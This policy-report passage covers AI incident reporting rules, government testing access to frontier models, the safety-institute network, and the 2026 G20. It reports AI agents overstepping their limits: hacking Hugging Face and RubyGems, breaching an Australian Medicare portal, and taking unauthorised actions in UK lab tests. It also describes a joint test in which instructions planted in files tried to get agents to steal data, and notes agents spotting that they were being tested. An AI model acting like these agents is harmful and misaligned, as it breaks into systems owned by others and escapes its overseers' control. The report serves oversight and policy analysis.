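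OpenAI's reports to the European Commission show how much this vagueness leaves to the company's judgment. Officials said in CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both privately told the Commission about hacking by their models before the public knew. OpenAI formally reported the Hugging Face attack. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, it filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry that its agents had targeted in May. Independent researchers revealed that case and said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm that claim. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

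The record on another case is less clear. Between May and July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, asked about the case in September, confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but would not say when. Eleven days later, Euractiv reported that the company had not reported the wiki incident. The spokesman may have meant the report on Hugging Face, which would be consistent with Euractiv's account and would mean that OpenAI had formally reported only the worst of the three incidents.

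### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how these rules would work on a case that none of their drafters had in mind. The fullest account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026 in Canberra (still 18 June in California), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found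 no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. By Australian dates, that was 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

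The government then added its own delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff first noticed the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. This delay came from the choice of recipient, so a reporting deadline would not have prevented it.

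Under the OECD's definitions, the failed attempt on the health institute was at most a hazard. The Medicare breach was arguably an incident, because an intruder read private files on a government server, which one could call harm to property. It was hardly a serious incident, since nobody was injured and no service stopped.

In Europe, the code of practice allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August, a report would have been due by 17 August. But OpenAI could have objected on at least three grounds: the breach may not have been serious enough, it took place outside the EU, and it involved an internal model, whereas the AI Act exempts much research and testing done before a model reaches the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), an article in Lawfare, argues that the Hugging Face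 incident was reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. The Medicare breach did less damage, so the case for reporting it is weaker. Article 73 would not have applied, because it covers neither internal research agents nor incidents in Australia.

California's 15-day deadline under SB 53 would have fallen on 27 August, but that law probably did not apply either. The Future Society's summary of it mentions autonomous criminal conduct without human oversight, which closely resembles the Medicare breach, but in the statute that phrase is part of the definition of a catastrophic risk, which must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that reads a few files falls far short of that threshold. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August if the RAISE Act had been in force and had covered the breach.

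Australia had no reporting rule for such a case. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to its parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Even if all the foreign laws had applied, OpenAI would have had to report to Brussels, Sacramento and Albany, but not to Canberra. If Australia and the United States had agreed on the hypothetical clause discussed earlier, which makes any unauthorised entry a trigger, Canberra would have had a report by 17 August, more than three weeks before the email.

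The government responded on 10 November by accepting all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that a model's developer did not intend. A new safety regulator would enforce it. The government has not said how soon after an incident companies would have to report it. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a reporting law, which suggests that the principle of mandatory reporting is no longer the main obstacle. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observed at the end of November that companies still decided how, when and what to report. This was true of Australia, and the RubyGems case suggests that it was partly true of the EU, where a company is the first to judge whether an incident is serious.

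### Secrecy, liability and borders

Companies are reluctant to let competitors see a full incident report because it has to explain why a model misbehaved, which may reveal how they trained it. In a 2025 review of company practice, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but it was unclear how they used the agreement.

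Participants at the Athens Roundtable proposed a trusted intermediary, modelled on the centres through which companies in other industries exchange information about cyberattacks. It would collect reports and pass them on in anonymous or aggregated form. They also proposed that governments create a safe harbour in competition law, so that rivals could discuss accidents without facing an antitrust case. The safe harbour seems more useful, because so few companies build frontier models that anyone in the industry could probably guess who had sent an anonymous report.

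Some details of an incident are dangerous if the wrong people see them, whichever company is reporting. OpenAI's email described a way into a government server, and the tabled messages show that officials worried the company might publicise the breach before the government was ready to. An aggregated report would not have helped, because Services Australia needed to know exactly which portal to repair. It would be better to send different reports to different readers at different times. The owner of the affected system would receive the technical detail at once, other governments a short warning, and the public an account after the repair. Europe allows an incomplete first report, so a company could send the quick warning before it finishes its investigation.

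Legal liability is harder to deal with, because a company's report may become evidence against it. Fear of punishment keeps companies quiet, as in older industries, but participants in London also saw problems with the alternatives. Companies write poor reports if they only want to comply, and leave out serious harm if reporting is voluntary. The Future Society therefore recommends a duty to report severe incidents and a voluntary channel for near misses. The Commission assures companies only that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in it. Australia is considering a stronger measure that would give companies some protection from penalties if they report on time, according to Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. It is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm.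 A company's lawyers will want to know whether the protection covers that offence before they let an engineer write a candid report.

The voluntary channel would also rely on companies to report their own near misses when they have the least reason to do so. It may still be the best option, because if companies had to report every hazard, somebody would have to define "plausibly" well enough for a court. California's law may offer a middle way. It narrowly defines the few events that companies must report before any harm occurs, and excludes deception that a developer provoked in a test designed for that purpose.

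None of this ensures that a report crosses a border. SB 53 lets Californian officials pass reports to the federal government but has no provision for sharing them with foreign governments. By contrast, the nuclear accident treaty that states concluded after Chernobyl requires governments to notify one another. Most participants in London favoured cross-border arrangements for AI, because a company in one country may train a model that runs in a second and does damage in a third. Others doubted that countries with different risk tolerances, institutions and allies would accept common standards. This objection is strongest against a common definition of a serious incident, which Washington and Beijing would also need for their planned channel. It has less force against a duty to warn owners when a model has broken into their systems. Australia and California could agree that Services Australia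 should have been told in August even if they disagree about catastrophic risk.

The Future Society suggests that international institutions set up secure channels for incidents that affect several countries, and that the network of AI safety institutes develop common protocols for sharing information. Unlike many regulators, the institutes have the expertise to understand a technical report, but they generally cannot compel a company to send one. The Future Society warns that giving the institutes enforcement powers would damage the voluntary relationships through which companies let them test models before release.

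## Access for government testers: the network of AI safety institutes

Incident reports cover what has already gone wrong, so government testers have to examine a model themselves to find out what it might do next. Few laws require developers to give them access, and the AI safety institutes therefore rely mostly on what companies agree to show them.

### What testers can see

Evaluation access can mean anything from an ordinary customer account to a look at a company's internal records.

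| Access | What testers can learn | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a released model | How the model behaves for ordinary users | Bad publicity, though any customer could cause that |
| Testing before release | Dangerous abilities, while the developer can still change or delay the model | A late launch, or a leak about an unannounced product |
| Testing with safeguards reduced or removed | What the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards | Theft or misuse of a more dangerous version |
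| Seeing internal documents | How the company trained, tested and used the model | Loss of trade secrets, and evidence for a regulator or a lawsuit |

Safeguards include training that makes a model refuse certain requests and separate filters that block dangerous questions or answers. If testers ask a protected model to plan a cyberattack and it refuses, they learn that the refusal works, but not whether the model could have planned the attack. Developers therefore often give the American institute, CAISI, versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency.)

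Government testers most need pre-release access when a model may never be released publicly, because a customer account would not let them test it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a network, which it did in three of ten attempts.

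Even with generous access to a model, testers can learn some things only from documents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing records of its own agents' work, and no test of a released model would have revealed it. Companies also have more reason to withhold documents than any other kind of access.

Companies that give testers access also risk embarrassment. In August 2026 the British institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic agents had taken unauthorised actions during its laboratory tests. Investigators found no harm outside the laboratory, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic acknowledged that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had contributed to the incident.

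### The network and its change of name

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made promises about testing, as some had at Bletchley Park, and governments issued a statement of intent that led to the institutes' international network. The network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes the members as "technical organisations" that aim to advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks, and suggest solutions. The members therefore negotiate as technical bodies, and most cannot commit their governments to much.

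China was not a founding member and has not joined since, although Washington and Beijing now plan to exchange testing practices directly. Members can still test Chinese models because several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough chips can run such a model and try to remove its safeguards. But the members cannot count on seeing a Chinese model before its release, and they have no Chinese colleagues with whom to agree on what a result means. Beijing may also see the American institute as an awkward partner, since NIST lists a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of its testing agreements.

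In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflects "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. In that announcement, the word "safety" appears only in the old name, and the benefits mentioned are public trust, innovation and business opportunities. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. A name without the word was probably easier for the Trump administration to accept, and the United States is still listed as a member.

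The network's work changed less than its name. When the members met in Paris in February 2025, their joint test was already meant to "advance the science of AI model evaluations" and develop common practices, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

### Testing together

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the Paris exercise, the network's second, which examined how well evaluations work in different languages. People who knew the languages caught errors in the automated scoring, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. A single institute would have struggled to find enough of these people, which gave the institutes a practical reason to work together.

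The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents in two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. The European Union's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), lists nine participants, which do not include the United States.

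In the half that Singapore led, the testers gave two models simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but the agent had to read a file in which the testers had planted an instruction to steal data or money. In a third group, a careless agent could do damage by accident, for example by posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. Human annotators marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. Two other models marked the same attempts so that the institutes could see whether AI could replace the annotators.

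The larger, closed-weight model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller, open-weight model averaged 23%. In the previous exercise, which used conversations, pass rates had reached about 99%. Seah and colleagues conclude that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots, but they are cautious because the two exercises used different models and topics.

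The pass rates are also hard to interpret on their own. An agent failed if it helped a fraudster, refused a harmless request or couldn't operate its tools, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English went wrong in execution. A more capable agent might make fewer execution errors but also commit fraud more successfully. Each result comes from a single run, and a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. Some agents also identified the test as a simulation, which may have affected their behavior.

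The finding about AI judges is more useful to other evaluators. One judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. They were usually too lenient. In one task, the agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. An institute that relied on such judges to save money would overestimate how safe agents are.

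The annotators also disagreed with each other, for example on whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. Seah and colleagues recommend that testers agree on such cases before they start. The disagreement resembles the dispute over what counts as a serious incident, but the institutes could settle it by discussion because no one would be fined as a result.

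This part of the exercise required no special access. Most of the tasks came from public collections, Kenya wrote ten, and testers only needed to query the models, which the report doesn't name. Nine governments can easily run such tests together, but if they wanted to test an unreleased model, its developer would have to trust all nine.

### Agreeing on methods

By February 2026 the network's members had drawn on their experience to agree on several principles, which the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists. Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they run it, report their methods so that others can repeat the evaluation, include estimates of uncertainty, and check records of what the model did for signs that something went wrong. The members had not agreed on how flexible report templates should be or what information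 evaluators should share.

At their next technical meeting, in Seoul later that year, they presented the network's first best-practice guidance. It advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting the best performance out of a model. It builds on a NIST publication, so American methods have influenced the network even though the United States stayed out of the agent tests. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, along with papers by individual members on the questions left open in February. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, while withholding data on weapons and cyberattacks and details of how to bypass safeguards. France's institute advised institutes with little time or money to begin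 by asking which decision a test would inform and what result would change it.

The network issued its first guidance about 20 months after its launch, which is quick by the standards of international negotiation. Its members didn't need a treaty to produce it, or a minister's approval of every benchmark. The guidance doesn't oblige any company to hand over a model.

### How the American and British institutes get their models

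Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements with developers. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. When CAISI announced agreements with three more developers in May 2026, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements allow experts from other parts of the government to take part and allow testing in classified settings. CAISI can use its findings to encourage improvements, which NIST also describes as voluntary.

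A month later, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House), created a second way for the government to gain access to the same laboratories' models. It instructs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to design a voluntary framework with developers. The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. The government would have its 30 days with a model before the developer passes it to the first outside users, "other trusted partners" whom the developer and the government choose together. The order lists protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against insiders, presumably officials or contractors who might leak or steal what they see.

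The length of access was disputed. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A month is a long time for a company racing its competitors to launch, but the framework is voluntary, so the company can offer less time or none.

NIST is only consulted, through its director and the commerce secretary. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models, and leaves unclear whether the new framework will connect to CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) is more optimistic and thinks the order may build on CAISI's work, because so much of the government's technical expertise is there. The order's benchmarks cover only cyber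 capabilities, while CAISI also looks at biological and chemical risks, so moving the work to the NSA would narrow it.

The choice of agency also matters for other countries' institutes. CAISI is their counterpart in the network and can exchange methods with them, whereas the NSA's benchmarks are classified. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers but does not mention allied governments. A foreign institute might qualify as a "trusted partner", since the order does not rule it out, but the US government would have a say in the decision.

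Under similar voluntary agreements, Britain's institute gets access to models before they are deployed, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so its institute depends on American companies, which have to follow American law.

### When Washington restricts a model

On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used export control law to impose a licensing system on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that expressly created no such system. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic applied the controls to every location outside the United States and every foreign person within it, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed. The controls barred foreign governments, companies and private users, as well as Anthropic employees who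 were not US citizens, according to Fortune (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written support for its position.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, according to the University of Surrey. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that companies in allied countries and cyber defenders working for America's international partners lost access without warning. TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Downing Street asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

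The government relaxed the restriction in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News (2026), and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, as Fortune (2026) reported. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations. Also in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, according to SC Media UK.

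The British institute fared better than most foreign users. eWeek reports that it was still allowed to test Mythos 5 when access was otherwise limited to selected American organisations. It is less clear what it could do in the first two weeks, when the directive had no known exception for allied testers. The episode shows at least that the US government can cut off a foreign institute overnight and can also choose to restore its access.

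The institute lost access again, this time without any export control. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September and, according to the Financial Times, did not give it to the institute first, although comparable American organisations had received it. The institute confirmed in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks.

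Anthropic has not explained the decision. It had just paused some external cyber evaluations after the summer's incidents, which might be part of the reason but would not explain why American organisations got the model. British officials suspected a protectionist turn that matched the Trump administration's wishes. But the government pointed out in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that only the week before, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release.

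The suspicion looked stronger later in September, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Such a request has no legal force, but a company that had lost two products for most of June because of a letter from the commerce secretary had reason to take it seriously.

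On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) treated this as the end of the hold, but the minister's statement was more limited. The only model he named, Gemini 4 Argon, comes from Google, which was not part of the reported request. He said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the newest models as a result of talks with Washington. He also said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

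Observers disagreed about how bad this was. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wrote on LinkedIn that any British strategy relying on the institute beyond the next two years was "unserious". In his view, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thought safety in general would suffer, because he considers the British institute more capable overall than CAISI. If he is right, a model that only CAISI tests is tested less well, which leaves Americans worse off too. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

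### Source code and a right of access

A government that wanted to follow this advice would have to check its trade agreements, many of which restrict demands for source code, the instructions programmers write to create software. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, forbids each country to require "the transfer of, or access to, a source code of software" from another member's company as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in the code. It is meant to stop governments from making foreign firms give up their secrets, perhaps to a local competitor, in return for market access.

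Under an exception, regulators and courts may require a company to make its code available "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", as long as they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. An inquiry into one accident clearly qualifies. A standing rule that every developer must submit its code before every release is much less certain to qualify, because a trade lawyer could argue that such a rule is not "specific".

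The trans-Pacific agreement, the CPTPP, to which five of the network's ten members belong, has an older version of the clause. This version covers only mass-market software and leaves out software for critical infrastructure. It lets governments require changes to code so that software complies with their laws, but it has no equally explicit exception for regulators who want to read the code. It also protects only companies from other member countries, and the United States is not a member.

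These clauses restrict evaluation access less than they appear to. Testers need a working copy of a model to query it, but they don't need its source code, even if they are testing it before release and without safeguards. Neither agreement mentions model weights, which are not source code in the usual sense. The clauses matter more to a regulator who wants to see how a company trained its model or built its filters.

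The United States used to be a leading advocate of such clauses. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for a source-code rule in the World Trade Organization's talks on electronic commerce, and for rules on the free movement and storage of data. The US trade representative's office said that many countries were reconsidering these subjects and that it wanted to leave "policy space" for the debate at home. The text that the organisers of the talks published in July 2024 had no source-code clause. The US change of position kept the restriction from spreading through the WTO, but existing agreements stayed in force, so Canada and Mexico were still bound by it.

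The European Union has gone furthest towards a legal right of access. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is a connection through which one program can use another. Companies that refuse risk a fine. But the Act applies to models on the European market, so the Commission has a much weaker claim to a model that a company has released only to selected American partners. The Act also gives no access to the other institutes in the network.

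A national law of this kind works because companies want to sell in the country that passed it, but it would work badly against an American export control. If Britain required Anthropic to hand over a model that the Commerce Department had forbidden it to share with foreigners, the company could obey only one of the two governments, and it would almost certainly obey its own. The staff of the two institutes could quickly agree on how to test the model, but it would take an agreement between their governments to let an allied institute keep its access when Washington restricts everyone else's.

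## The AI summits and the 2026 G20

Governments have had regular opportunities to agree on access. Britain hosted an AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea in Seoul in May 2024, France in Paris in February 2025 and India in New Delhi in February 2026. In 2026 the United States also put AI on the agenda of the G20, whose members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. China and Russia are members, so a G20 text on disclosure or testing would reach further than anything the G7 could adopt.

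### Two texts at Bletchley Park

Britain persuaded a wide group to sign a general text and a smaller group to support a more specific one. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the general text, the Bletchley Declaration, as James and Suleiman (2023) reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, the signatories "encourage all relevant actors to provide context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about those actors' plans for dealing with harmful capabilities. A company could hardly breach this, because the passage names no particular document and lets each company decide what suits its context.

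A more specific text, on testing, followed a day later. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union as participants, along with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. China is not listed. The participants agreed that governments have a role in seeing that outsiders test frontier models. The UK government described this as a move away from leaving that responsibility solely with companies. The participants also hoped to share test results with other countries "where relevant" and to develop common standards in due course. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said leading companies had agreed to "deepen access" to their models, according to Quartz.

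None of this obliged a company to hand over a model, but it named an activity and the people who should take part in it. The smaller group, without China, got closer to evaluation access than the larger one had the day before. China may not have refused anything, since the host could have reserved the testing session for allies.

The summit did not aim to produce binding rules, and some campaigners objected to its whole approach. In Context's *Britain's AI Summit*, Clara Maguire of The Citizens, a journalism non-profit, rejected the idea of giving technology companies a forum to report to world leaders on their own voluntary promises.

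### What companies promised in Seoul

Six months later, companies made more detailed promises than any government had. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit. The clauses on thresholds and transparency leave much to the company's judgment.

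| Subject | What the company promised | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | To state when a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it chose that point | It consults its home government "as appropriate" |
| Monitoring | To assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and how close it is | It makes the assessment, and considers outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
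| Response | Not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold | It sets the threshold |
| Public disclosure | To be open about how it carries out the commitments | It may withhold details that would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information if the harm from revealing it outweighs the public benefit |
| Disclosure to governments | To share more detail with trusted actors, including its home government | Again, only "as appropriate" |
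| Outside scrutiny | To explain how outsiders help to assess its risks and its framework | It has to explain how they do so "if at all" |

Companies have promised to follow their own procedures if they cross a threshold in the first row, but they have no specific duty to tell a government that they have crossed it. The commitments don't require incident reports either. That may partly explain why, a year later, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at five leading developers.

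The most detailed assessment of the results is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) by Stelling, Murray and colleagues. They scored the frameworks that 12 companies had published on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Most companies had not put a number on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities that would make them pause development.

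A company could score low and still have kept its Seoul commitment, because the scoring criteria are much stricter than the Seoul text, which even a weak framework could satisfy. Twelve of the 20 signatories published a framework, which is a fair result for a voluntary scheme. The summit wasn't responsible for all of these frameworks, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both published theirs in 2023. The scores also measure only what companies wrote, not whether they followed their frameworks when a launch date was near.

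In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, with proposals to discuss before the summit in France. China attended but did not sign.

### Two refusals in Paris

France widened the subject to include jobs, energy use and access to AI for poorer countries. About 60 signatories, including China, supported the Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, took note of the companies' voluntary commitments and promised to continue work on AI transparency, but left out the shared thresholds. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Computer Weekly that the statement failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits and contained no tools for holding companies accountable.

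The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement. Vice President JD Vance gave the clearest account of the American reasons in his speech at the summit, where he warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. A British government spokesman said the government agreed with much of the text but objected that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security.

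Britain's later actions were consistent with its explanation. Days after the summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and made national security a founding principle of its approach, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Britain may also have wanted to avoid a public split with the new Trump administration, but its stated objection was plausible without that motive.

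The two objections conflicted. France could have met the British one by adding detail on governance and security, but more detail on governance would probably have made the text less acceptable to the United States. To win back the Americans, France would have had to cut some of the statement's already limited content.

India's summit a year later avoided such refusals. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The declaration relies on voluntary, industry-led measures for the security of AI systems. Some developers separately promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their models and to improve evaluations in different languages. Usage statistics could help a labour ministry, but they don't show a government tester what an unreleased model can do.

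### The host's agenda

Each host focused the summit on its own concerns, and the name changed to match, from the AI Safety Summit in Britain to the AI Action Summit in France and the AI Impact Summit in India. The G20 gives its host even more influence because it has no permanent secretariat. The country that holds the presidency for the year organises the working groups, invites the guests and prepares the drafts.

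*The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) describes an analysis of 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024. Germany emphasised AI in financial services, Argentina AI in education, Indonesia AI in tourism, and Brazil the danger of biased algorithms in hiring. Japan's presidency in 2019 produced the non-binding G20 AI Principles, which it took from the OECD. Turobov reads this record as nine years of steady cooperation, because no document described AI as a race. But the hosts also chose the subject, and a presidency lasts one year, so a theme that depends on one country's presidency has only that long to become something lasting.

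South Africa's 2025 G20 presidency focused on development. Its digital ministers' meeting ended with the *Digital Economy Working Group Chair's Statement* (2025), which didn't need every member's agreement. The leaders' declaration in Johannesburg called for "human-centered" AI and for capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack skills, institutions or compute. The United States did not attend the summit or join the declaration, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

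Washington took over the G20 presidency days later and cut the working groups from 16 to four, covering growth and deregulation, energy, innovation, and trade, as NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would not invite South Africa's government to any G20 meeting that year but would invite Poland, which is not a member, according to Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*.

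### The Carolina Principles

Before G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 September 2026, a White House official said that the United States, as host, would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, argued that this was a dispute about procedure, because the United States was trying to prevent institutions that could write rules rather than proposing better ones. Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public trust and safety, according to Mint's *AI rules vs innovation*. The speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia in person, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg by video.

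On 2 September the ministers adopted a joint statement and a set of Carolina Principles by consensus. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) that "all 20 countries" had agreed. His count may be right, because the G20 has 21 members and the United States, as host, had left out South Africa. Excluding South Africa, the member with which it had quarrelled most openly, was part of how the United States obtained unanimity.

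The published text of the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) does not call on members to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, although Eastland reported for Bloomberg, in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, that it does. In the text, ministers aim to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and to reserve new regulation for problems that existing law cannot handle. They also call on members to make their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty", while allowing for international discussions. A government could still create an AI regulator and argue that existing law had left a gap. Either the Americans never put their request into the draft or they dropped it to get everyone's agreement.

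Neither the principles nor the G20 ministers' statement calls for AI developers to disclose information, report incidents or let governments test their models. Both texts repeatedly use the words "transparent" and "transparency", but about matters such as research funding, public procurement, standard-setting and supply chains. The "real-world testing" in the principles means trials that help a product reach the market sooner. Ministers also aim to weigh the cost of delayed adoption when they regulate, and a company could cite that aim to argue against a long period of testing before release.

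A government that wants more could build on two documents. The Carolina Principles support international technical standards and voluntary exchanges of best practice, and the ministers' statement encourages members to "advance measurement science for AI". The AI safety institutes already work on this, so their governments could present common evaluation methods as an application of the principles rather than a challenge to them.

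### How consent removes duties

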